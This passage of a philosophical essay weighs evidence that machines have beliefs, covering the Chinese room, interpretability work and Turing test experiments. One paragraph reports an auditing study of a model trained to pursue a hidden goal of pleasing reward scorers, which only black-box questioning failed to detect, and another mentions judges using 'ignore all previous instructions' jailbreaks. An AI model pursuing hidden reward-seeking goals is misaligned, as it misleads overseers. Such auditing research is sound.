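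McDermott thinks the judge is still talking to actors at every point in this series. He concludes that a table written by people would pass on their thoughts, so it couldn't be used to show that a mindless machine can pass the test. Block had anticipated part of this argument by comparing his machine with a two-way radio. He says both carry somebody else's intelligence, but the person at the far end of a radio hears the questions, while the machine's programmers never do. This difference hardly matters to the judge, because in both cases the thoughts belong to somebody other than X.

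McDermott then describes how the table could come into being without actors. Suppose somebody writes a program that models the aunt's mind so well that we would credit it with beliefs. Software tools can rewrite a program to run faster without changing what it does. One method, loop unrolling, writes out a repeated step several times in a row. Because the test lasts only an hour, one could in principle unroll the whole program into an immense list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". The result is Block's table. McDermott sees no plausible point in the rewriting at which the program would lose its mental states.

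The lack of a sharp boundary proves less than he needs, since gradual changes can still add up to a real difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The rewriting also requires something to work out what the aunt would say at each point in a conversation, and the obvious way to do this is to run the model. The thinking would then happen while the table is being made, as it does with the actors.

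McDermott is right that a judge who opened the cabinet and found a lookup table could not conclude that no mind had been involved without knowing how the table was made. He also points out that any program that runs for an hour and always answers the same messages in the same way has a branching tree like Block's, even if it reasons its way to each reply. Such a tree shows what a machine would say in every situation, but not how it gets from one reply to the next.

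### The man with the rulebook

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) puts a person in the place of a computer's processor. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes the rules tell him to, and passes them back. The rules are so good that readers outside take the answers for a native speaker's, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, or for having any intentional state.

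The rulebook could set out any program, including McDermott's model of the aunt before anyone unrolled it, so it need not contain stored replies. On Searle's view, most of what the engineer could report about X is therefore irrelevant, because the judge needs to learn only that X works entirely by running a program. Turing's judge already knows this about whichever witness is the machine, so a label reading "machine" would defeat the attribution just as effectively as an open cabinet.

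According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone. The understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the man's notes. One could make the same mistake about a Chinese speaker by examining her brain cells one by one, finding none that understands Chinese, and concluding that she doesn't either. McDermott calls this mistake "misplaced anthropomorphism". One imagines a person doing the job of some part of a computer, then attributes that person's understanding, or lack of it, to the computer.

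Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply do not accept the man's own report as decisive. If asked in Chinese where he grew up, he might follow the rules and write "Harbin", but if asked in English, he would say "Leeds". His head might then contain two sets of beliefs. Searle found this absurd, but others find it no stranger than the rest of the thought experiment.

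Both sides agree about everything anybody could see in the room, so a closer look won't settle the dispute. Searle regarded brains as machines and held that anything with causal powers equal to a brain's could think. But he did not give the engineer a way to recognise those powers, so a judge who accepts his argument has reason to be suspicious of any program but doesn't know what to look for instead.

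### When the likeness is a copy

A hoverfly has a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting. Stripes are fairly good evidence of a sting until you learn that the hoverfly's ancestors survived by looking like wasps. After that, you would expect a hoverfly to have stripes anyway, so you need some other reason to fear it.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober apply this reasoning to whether machines are conscious, meaning whether they have subjective experiences such as feeling pain. If aliens behaved in sophisticated ways, Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume them conscious, because it would be a strange coincidence if such behaviour came with consciousness in us but not in them. They do not extend this presumption to a machine that people have designed to reproduce the outward signs of human consciousness, because the design already explains the signs. They therefore reject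 the principle that we should apply the same behavioural tests to everybody, a principle close to what Turing asked of Jefferson.

This defeater depends only on the machine's origin. The judge needs to know that somebody built or trained it to talk as people do, but not how it works. Schwitzgebel and Pober claim that its resemblance to us is then no longer a reason to think it is conscious, though they do not infer that it lacks consciousness.

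The argument applies only partly to beliefs and desires, because some things are easier than others to copy without having what they normally indicate. A hoverfly can grow stripes without growing venom, and a machine without teeth can copy the sentence "My tooth hurts" from people who had toothache. But suppose the judge describes an imaginary town, street by street, and then asks X for the shortest way from the bakery to the school if the bridge is closed. X cannot have copied the answer, because nobody has asked about this town before. To keep giving right answers as the judge closes one road after another, X must keep track of the streets. The history of copying doesn't settle whether keeping track of them amounts to having beliefs about them.

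Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences may fully explain why a language model produces such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the suggestion that the model has experiences. They don't think the same holds for reasoning. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Predicting what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, so the fact that a model was trained on such exercises is no evidence that it failed to learn logic from them.

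### Failed tests and causal histories

*Deflating Deflationism* examines two general strategies for debunking attributions of mental states to language models. One is to look for failures that a real ability would have prevented. If a pupil does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor starts to wonder whether the pupil has memorised the answers rather than understood arithmetic. Similarly, a language model may solve a puzzle about somebody's false belief, then fail when the experimenter changes a small detail.

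A judge can look for such failures through a text channel, but may need some knowledge of the mechanism to interpret them. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks, which in this case might be "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a limit of perception. Seeing the mechanism here removes a reason to think the model can't count to three.

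They also point out that people fail in similar ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Language models have made a comparable mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer after the experimenter changed the story so that the mother died. The Moses mistake doesn't show that people can't reason, so failing the riddle isn't enough to show that a model can't.

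This defence could excuse too much, because if every failure has an innocent explanation, no amount of testing would count against the attribution. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count, but they don't say how bad it would have to be, because the answer depends on what we take a belief to be. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of having a belief, a model without it has no beliefs, however reliable its answers, but if it only tends to accompany belief in believers like us, its absence proves little.

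The other strategy appeals to the causal history of the model's abilities or of a particular reply. Some debunkers say, as Stalker did, that this history makes the mental explanation unnecessary. Their argument requires the mechanical explanation both to compete with the mental one and to be better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that "it is only predicting the next word" is better. One can say this of any output afterwards without being able to predict what the model will get right. If we suppose that the model can work out what other people believe, we can at least predict that it will succeed at other tasks that depend on this ability.

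The mental explanation may still be wrong. A third hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns in the puzzles it has read, also makes predictions, and these conflict with the mental explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues recognise this, but reply that next-word prediction is consistent with both hypotheses and so isn't evidence for pattern matching. The engineer would have to find the pattern matching itself. Such a specific finding could be a good defeater, as Block's table is, whereas "it multiplies matrices" is true of the model on either hypothesis.

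Other debunkers argue that a model's history rules out mental states. One argument is that a model can't understand language because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Another is that it can't feel pain because it has no body. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's states of mind from what they write, or from further training in which people rate its replies. Cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body. These objections show that the debunkers haven't proved their case, but they don't show that the models have minds.

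In their modest positive proposal, Grzankowski and colleagues, a team of four that includes two Google employees, take people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models as a starting point that further evidence could overturn. This gives popular opinion a lot of weight, considering how readily students attributed wants to a furry object with a beeper. The proposal is stronger where it says what a belief might minimally require. On an account that goes back to Fodor, a belief is an internal state that has a content, such as that the bridge is closed, and that affects behaviour as folk psychology says a belief with that content should. A machine could have such a state without feelings or self-awareness, and an engineer could look for it.

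### What the engineer might find

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a research programme he called propositional interpretability. Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system does by studying its internal workings. Chalmers wants it to produce explanations in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes like belief or desire towards a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". One challenge he sets is "thought logging", which means building a device that would keep a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely.

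Finding out what a system believes is much harder than finding out what topic it is processing. A researcher may discover a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a text mentions bridges. This doesn't show whether the system takes the bridge to be open or closed, or merely registers that somebody has asked. Finding information about the bridge inside the system isn't enough either, because the system might never use it. The researcher has to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. If the altered state makes the system send people round by the ford, tell drivers to allow more time and advise the baker to deliver early, it affects behaviour in many of the ways we expect a belief to.

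Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an experiment of this type in 2025. They asked a model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They built a substitute for parts of the model that was easier to interpret, and traced which features, or recognisable patterns of internal activity, influenced the reply. A feature for the word "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, and the finished line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the model itself, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

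The state worked much as an intention to end the line with "rabbit" would. It came before the words and shaped several of them, and when the researchers replaced it, the model wrote a different line to suit the replacement. Changing one entry in Block's table would not change the words leading up to it. But the tracing gave a satisfactory account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the stand-in doesn't match the model exactly. The "intention" also concerned a single line of verse, so it was much narrower than a desire for a career in poetry.

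In another experiment at Anthropic that year, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a goal that affected many conversations. They trained a model on invented documents which said that the scoring programs used in AI training gave higher scores to responses with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to produce most of these features, and it went on to produce others that it had only read about. Folk psychology would explain this by a desire to score well and beliefs about what scores well, since a new belief is enough to produce new behaviour when the desire is already there.

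Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who did not know the purpose of the training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and its training documents, and all three discovered the hidden goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as Turing's judge would, and failed. Only one team worked under that restriction, so its failure may partly reflect luck or skill. The successful teams also had the documents, so we can't tell how much they could have learned from the internal workings alone.

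## Experiments in which the machine stays hidden

Judges in a Turing test often fail to identify the machine. In Jones and Bergen's newest test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges chatted for fifteen minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, the judges picked it as the human in 59 per cent of games.

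### Three-party tests

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen had already run a five-minute version with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, wrote the first message in each, and at the end said which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. In a typical conversation, each side sent about four messages.

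Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models only a brief prompt, with instructions to convince the judge that they were human and some background, such as recent news. Other models also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges could recognize a weak program as a machine.

| Machine | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
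|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The fifteen-minute test had 205 new participants, and its conversations were nearly three times as long. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 did worse because the judges had more time or because it was a different model.

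The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, and without it neither GPT model did significantly better than a program from the 1960s. A few lines about slang and shyness presumably don't improve a model's understanding, so the judges must have been responding largely to something other than understanding. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific group, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69 per cent of games.

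### What the judges asked

Judges mostly made small talk. In 61 per cent of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which are closer to what Turing had in mind.

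The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway. Asking about the weather or human experience worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so many descriptions of being in love, or of wind on the face, that they can easily produce another.

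When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27 per cent) or conversational flow (23 per cent). Some could only say that it felt right. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was the witness's ignorance, as when a judge wrote that "they didn't know something that any AI should know". Some judges took ELIZA for a person because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI, so their verdicts didn't show that they found it intelligent.

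### Whether the judges had a fair chance

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, obtained nearly the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They set no time limit and excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the test with the machine. Of 37 judges, 36 identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. They also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man imitates a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges were right.

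They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes, since their judges took a median of about twelve minutes to identify the machine. But their own results don't support this very well. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in every game that ended within five minutes. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute test also counts against this explanation. The model and its prompt seem a likelier one. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and it was prompted to use formal language, whereas the successful persona used slang. Neither team tried that persona without a time limit.

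The party game matters because Turing asked whether judges would go wrong as often with a machine as with a man. To meet that standard, a machine would need to reduce the judges' accuracy to about 43 per cent. Jones and Bergen's judges were right 41 per cent of the time with GPT-5. The two experiments used different people and rules, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, complain that Jones and Bergen offered no reward for a correct answer and made participants switch between judging and being judged. They ran their own experiment with a very small Llama model that was given a human persona. Judges who chatted with it alone for two minutes identified it 44 per cent of the time. Other judges, who had five minutes, a human witness to compare it with, and a bonus for a correct answer, identified it 71 per cent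 of the time. Rahimov and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so we don't know which change helped. The groups were also small, with 41 judges in the first and 31 in the second. Still, the result suggests that whether a machine passes can depend on how thorough the test is.

### Reading instead of asking

Turing's oral examination works because the examiner can follow up a suspicious answer, so a judge who only reads a transcript of someone else's questioning should do worse. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, called this arrangement a displaced Turing test. Their 109 readers were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the judges who had held the conversations.

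The readers were students, however, and the original judges had come from social media. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones drew both groups from the same student population, and the difference nearly disappeared. Readers were 60 per cent accurate and questioners 64 per cent, a gap that was not statistically significant. This comparison is better, but it doesn't prove that asking questions is useless, because questioners were still somewhat better at spotting machines, at 60 per cent against 53 for readers.

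Even so, four percentage points is a small gain for judges who could ask anything. One possible reason is that they didn't know what to ask. An oral examination about a sonnet needs an examiner who knows something about sonnets, and most people have had no practice examining a machine.

### Machines as judges

Researchers have run Watt's inverted test by giving language models the same kind of transcript to judge. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time, because it called 81 per cent of all witnesses human. Newer models do much better. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original human judges. When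 the machine had a persona, accuracy fell to 59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 40 per cent for the human judges.

GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in text, beat them all with 89 per cent. It did poorly only with ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time. Hager and colleagues point out that if a statistical detector can do this without any model of minds, success in the inverted test may not show that a judge has one. Watt also wanted a machine that made the same mistakes as people, but these models make fewer.

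The machines' success means the transcripts contained clues that the human judges missed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied this directly, using written answers instead of conversations. They showed each of 3,824 people a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two correct explanations of what a character was thinking or doing, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. On an accuracy scale where zero means guessing, people looking for the machine's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 but only 0.77 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.09 when telling its own answers from human ones.

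A simple statistical model could still distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's with about 92 per cent accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. Human judges paid little attention to these features and kept relying on length, which had helped them identify GPT-4 but didn't help with GPT-5. So a text channel hides a machine's identity less thoroughly than the judges' scores suggest. But a lack of typing errors is a poor reason to deny that something understands a story, especially when it explains the story correctly.

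### People taken for machines

In a three-party game, a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects a person, so GPT-4.5's human opponents lost 73 per cent of the time. Judges had to reject one of the two even if they found both convincing, and these losses therefore don't necessarily mean that the people seemed like machines.

Tests with a single witness are more informative, because the judge can call every witness human. In *Judging the Judges*, questioners recognised 71 per cent of the human witnesses and readers recognised 73 per cent. The readers in the 2024 study recognised only 58 per cent. Judges therefore mistook between about a quarter and two-fifths of the real people for machines. Readers in the later study judged one version of GPT-4o human more often than they did real people. That version had been prompted to write informally and misspell words. One judge was completely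 confident that a person was an AI, partly because the person claimed to have brought crisps and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends.

These errors, like the votes against Cynthia Clay, are some of the critics' best evidence against the text channel. But the channel was only part of the cause, because these judges had also been warned to expect machines, and such a warning makes any odd remark look like a sign of one.

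Even friends may not be much better at recognising one another once they are suspicious. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with both the researcher and the system, and picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, although 20 rounds are too few to rule out a moderate ability. Shared history makes a correspondent easier to recognise, but the rules discouraged personal questions such as "what did I give you for your birthday?", which a suspicious friend would ask first.

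### A channel thinner than text

People can sometimes find each other through a channel that carries no words. In a 2009 experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart, two blindfolded people in separate rooms each moved a cursor back and forth along an invisible line. A device under one finger gave the same brief touch signal whenever the cursor met the other person's cursor, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a constant distance. The participants had to click whenever they thought they had met the other person.

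About 66 per cent of participants' clicks fell on the other person, 23 per cent on the moving lure and 11 per cent on the fixed object. Participants clicked more on the person than on the lure because they met the person more often. On any single contact, they were about as likely to click for either. When the two people's cursors met, both felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. When a participant met the lure, only the participant turned back, because the person attached to the lure had felt nothing, and the lure soon moved away.

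The experiment supports Gallagher and Zahavi's view that interaction helps people recognise others, and it suggests that this can happen without a face or a voice. Text carries far more information than these touch signals did. However, the participants knew that another person was taking part and only had to find them. Their success shows that they could locate something that responded to them, but a program that turned back at every contact would presumably have attracted clicks as well. The experiment did not test whether participants could learn what the other person believed.

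### What "Which one is human?" leaves out

These experimenters asked the judges who was human, who was the machine, or where the other person was, but not what a witness believed or wanted. Judges can misidentify a player without doubting that the player has a mind. In the party game in Temtsin and colleagues' experiment, 21 of 37 judges mixed up the man and the woman, but presumably all of them thought that both players had beliefs.

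Jones and Bergen's judges also knew that exactly one of the two witnesses was human. A judge who decided which one it was would then take that witness to have beliefs and desires, but mainly because people have them. The conversation only helped the judge decide which witness to treat as a person.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in chat rooms of four for three minutes and asked everyone to name the humans, without saying how many there were. The 17 human participants sometimes mistook the models for humans, even though the models were small and wrote much longer messages than people did. Participants had no hint about the number of humans, but they were still asked to judge who was human rather than who had mental states.

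A question about beliefs may not get similar results, because even small changes of wording matter. Zhao and colleagues gave people two answers, one from a human and one from GPT-5. When they asked people to find the human's answer instead of GPT-5's, the score dropped from 0.77 to 0.27, even though finding one answer also identifies the other.

To measure attribution, an experimenter would have to ask about particular mental states, and about each witness separately. If a witness, X, has mentioned that the museum shuts at five, the judge could say how likely it is that X believes this, and whether X wants the judge to visit. Some judges should answer these questions without ever being asked whether X is human, since deciding that first would affect their other answers. It would also help to have judges bet on what X will do next. A judge who seriously thinks X believes the museum shuts at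 five should expect X to advise against setting out at half past four, whereas one who is only speaking figuratively may not want to bet.

The experiment would also need witnesses for comparison. ELIZA could be one of them. Judges who attribute beliefs to ELIZA as readily as to any other witness probably do so too freely for their answers to be informative. Some judges should meet two people and others two machines, so that no judge can infer what one witness is from the other.

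An experiment in which every witness stays hidden can't measure how much hiding a witness blocks the attribution of mental states, because it has no visible witness to compare with. To measure this, some judges would have to watch a human witness type while others received the same words from the same person through the text channel alone. If the second group attributed fewer beliefs and desires to that person, the difference would measure the effect of hiding the witness.

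## Experiments that reveal a body or an identity

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) compared chatbots replying in text on a screen with the same chatbots speaking through a visible person. Other experimenters have shown people a robot, changed only what people believed about a hidden partner, or let them watch a partner act without words. Few of them directly asked people whether the robot or partner had beliefs and desires.

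### A chatbot with a human body

Corti and Gillespie trained women to repeat aloud, almost immediately, whatever they heard through an earpiece. A chatbot supplied the words, and the researchers call the resulting speaker an "echoborg". They took the idea from psychologist Stanley Milgram, who spoke through children aged 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them. The teachers apparently noticed nothing wrong.

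One of the echoborg experiments was a Turing test with 41 judges. Each judge typed for ten minutes to a person and to Cleverbot, a chatbot that draws its replies from its past online conversations. Twenty-one judges read the answers on a screen. The other 20 heard two women speak the answers from about six feet away, and knew that neither woman was choosing her own words.

All 21 judges who read the answers identified the human correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them. That difference could easily be chance, so the body did not measurably help Cleverbot pass, but it did make Cleverbot seem more human. On a scale from 1 ("very mechanical and computer-like") to 10 ("very human-like"), Cleverbot's average rating was 2.1 by text and 4.1 when a woman spoke its words. The human witnesses averaged 8.8 by text and 8.2 through a speaker, which is not a reliable difference.

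The human witnesses' scores bear on the dispute about the veil because they come from the same sort of conversation with and without a body. People who talked sensibly seemed just as human when they typed. Corti and Gillespie infer that the body matters less as the conversation gets better. However, the human witnesses' scores had little room to rise above 8.8, and the face that judges saw belonged to somebody else. A witness's own face, reacting to what the judge had typed, might have made more difference.

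In another experiment, Corti and Gillespie told each of 58 people that their partner could be either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The replies always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Participants spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed what they said into Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read the replies, 11 thought that a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite a woman who spoke the replies.

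The remaining experiment came closest to ordinary life. Its 41 participants expected to chat with another participant, and nobody mentioned chatbots. Of the 21 who read the replies on a screen, 14 said they felt they had been talking to a computer. Only 3 of the 20 who had a face-to-face conversation said so, but 15 suspected that the woman was acting or following a script. Some guessed that the study was about how people treat someone who is shy or has a condition such as autism.

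These participants were certainly attributing intentional states, since someone who is acting intends you to believe something false. But they attributed them to the woman, who did have a mind, and were wrong only about which states she had. The experiment therefore shows that when a person is in the room, people take the words to be hers, not that they credit a machine with beliefs once it has a body. An echoborg hides the machine better than a teleprinter does, because nobody thinks to look for a chatbot behind a living person.

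The ratings from this experiment also show that "human-like" may mean little. Participants who met the woman gave her an average of 2.7 out of ten, while those who read the replies gave 3.0. Hardly anyone who met her doubted that she was human, so they must have been rating how she talked. The judges who gave Cleverbot a higher score when a woman spoke for it may likewise have been responding to her voice, without thinking that the program understood any more.

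Cleverbot and the two other chatbots in these experiments, Mitsuku and Rose, were much weaker than current language models. They often lost track of the conversation, so people sitting opposite the speaker had to make sense of many strange remarks. A current model would give people fewer reasons to suspect that the speaker was acting. If Corti and Gillespie are right that a body adds less when the conversation is better, a body should also raise a current model's rating less than it raised Cleverbot's. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, lists avatars and voices among the cues that make a program seem human, along with names and the word "I". It also argues that language alone conveys politeness, empathy and responsiveness, from which people quickly infer intentions. A typed conversation with a good model already has most of these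 cues.

### Four opponents and a brain scanner

In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) had twenty men play a game against four opponents: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a man, and BARTHOC Jr., a robot that looked like a five-year-old child from the waist up. The players first practised face to face with all four. They then played in a brain scanner, where they saw their opponent only in a picture shown for two seconds before each series of games.

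In each game, both players pressed a left or right button. If both pressed left, each got 20 points. If only one pressed right, that player got 20 and the other got 10. If both pressed right, neither got anything. Pressing right never earned more points than pressing left, but it was the only way to outscore the opponent. Krach and colleagues told the players to aim for a high score and to win, so the players had reason to guess what the opponent would do next.

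The opponents all played at random, but the players rated them as increasingly intelligent and fun to play against in the order laptop, Lego arms, BARTHOC Jr., man. Activity rose in the same order in the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex, two brain regions that are usually active when people think about what others believe or want. One player complained that BARTHOC Jr. "always knows what I am playing". After the scan, some players waved to BARTHOC Jr., but none waved to the laptop.

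Whoever complained about BARTHOC Jr. was attributing knowledge to a random sequence of button presses, and the robot's looks probably encouraged this. But BARTHOC Jr. also turned towards whoever was playing during the practice games, which the Lego arms could not do, and the players knew that three of their opponents were machines and one was a man. Appearance, behaviour and identity all changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. In the game itself, the players pressed the competitive button about 60 per cent of the time and reacted equally fast, whichever opponent they thought they were playing. If they had seriously believed that the man was planning his moves and the laptop wasn't, they might have played the two differently.

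Believing that an opponent is human can affect brain activity even when no body is visible. In *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002) scanned volunteers while they played stone, paper, scissors on a computer. The volunteers believed they were playing against the experimenter in one condition and a computer in the other, but their opponent's moves during the scans were random in both. Only one region, the anterior paracingulate cortex near the front of the brain, was more active when they believed they were playing against the experimenter. Earlier studies had found activity there when people thought about mental states.

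Gallagher and colleagues changed only a belief, but that belief had two parts. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, the volunteers understood that the computer followed simple, predetermined rules. They could therefore have been responding to the opponent's being human or to its being able to think about its moves. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, separated the two with 24 students and four supposed opponents:

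- a professional player of the game
- a person who read moves from a script
- an artificial intelligence that analysed the student's strategy
- a program that followed a script

All the moves were again random. The supposed humans failed to respond 3 per cent of the time, to discourage doubts, and none of the students questioned who they were playing.

Believing that the opponent was working out its moves increased activity across much of the network that people use to think about mental states, whether the students thought the opponent was a person or a machine. This activity overlapped with what Abu-Akel and colleagues recorded when the same students read stories about false beliefs. Believing that the opponent was human increased activity in only two regions of the network. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that people think about a human opponent's mind spontaneously, even when the opponent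 is only reading from a script. That fits Halpern's view that we presume another human being can think.

So a label reading "machine" did not stop the students from treating an opponent as a strategist. Their beliefs about the opponent's inner mechanism mattered more. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes a similar result with a visible robot called Tombatossals. Each participant sat beside the robot and watched a screen, and the two had to respond to different shapes. When the experimenters had described the robot as intelligent and active, participants' reaction times suggested that they were keeping its task in mind as well as their own. This effect disappeared when the experimenters had described the robot as a deterministic machine, even though its whole body was in view in both cases.

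Brain activity is indirect evidence of attribution. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a newer study of the same game, found activity in the expected regions but warns that differences in the social setting and the screen display could partly explain it. Abu-Akel and colleagues also designed their experiment around Dennett's intentional stance, which a student can take towards a program without believing that it wants anything.

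### The same words under two labels

Experimenters can label a message as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people messages written by a human or an AI. Labroots (2024) reports that they sometimes mislabeled the messages. This let them separate the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author.

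Researchers measured whether people felt "heard", meaning understood, validated and valued. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human ones did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI, and this effect was about as large as the advantage of the AI's messages. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI when every message was labeled correctly.

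Ratings of feeling heard are closer to a measure of mental-state attribution than judgments about who is human, because feeling heard includes thinking that somebody has understood you. But it also includes feeling valued. Someone who writes about losing her job might agree that the reply grasped what upset her, then learn that an AI wrote it and feel less valued because she doubts that it cares. Her rating would fall even though she still thought the AI had understood her.

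Part of the drop may have nothing to do with whether people attribute a mind to the machine. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. They assumed the AI had done all the work. Readers can judge a headline without deciding whether its author understands them, so an AI label can lower ratings simply because people distrust what AI produces. This distrust probably contributed to Yin and colleagues' result too.

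People can also rate a machine's words highly and still prefer a person. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, evaluators rated replies to other people and favoured the AI's replies even when they knew who had written them. The title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding. Participants in that study thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. The more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathic they found it and the more heard they felt, but this link was stronger when the author was human.

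These results conflict less than they seem to. People can rate a message as compassionate without attributing compassion to its author, just as they can call a sympathy card compassionate without supposing that the card feels anything. Their choice of whom to confide in probably depends more on who or what they think is replying.

People sometimes benefit from believing that they are talking to a machine. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 participants in total, about support after small unpleasant experiences such as a rude remark. In two of them, participants who believed that the support came from an AI were less afraid that their supporter would think badly of them, and felt better afterwards, than those who believed that it came from a colleague or a stranger. A further study found the same with real conversations.

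Fearing someone's bad opinion requires supposing that they can form one, so a weaker fear suggests a weaker attribution of mental states. Raveendhran and Foulk give two possible explanations for the weaker fear. People may think that an AI can't feel anything about them, or that it has no motive to judge them. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who thinks the AI has no motive to judge her might still believe that it has noticed her mistake.

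The label can have the opposite effect when the machine argues with people instead of comforting them. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which people discussed such beliefs with a language model labeled as either a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label found the model less neutral and more threatening, both to their freedom to make up their own minds and to their self-image. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back. Evidently, labeling a program as an AI doesn't ensure that people see it as having no agenda. They may suspect that the program wants to change their minds, or that the company that made it does, in which case they are attributing the intention to people.

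### Conduct without words

A non-verbal Turing test shows participants bodily behaviour instead of words. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011), participants exchanged glances with a face on a screen. They looked at one of two squares, and the face then looked at the same square or the other one. After six exchanges, they said whether a person or a computer had moved the eyes. They believed the person was sitting about four metres away behind a divider, but a program always controlled the face. The face followed the participant's gaze between zero and six times in each set of six.

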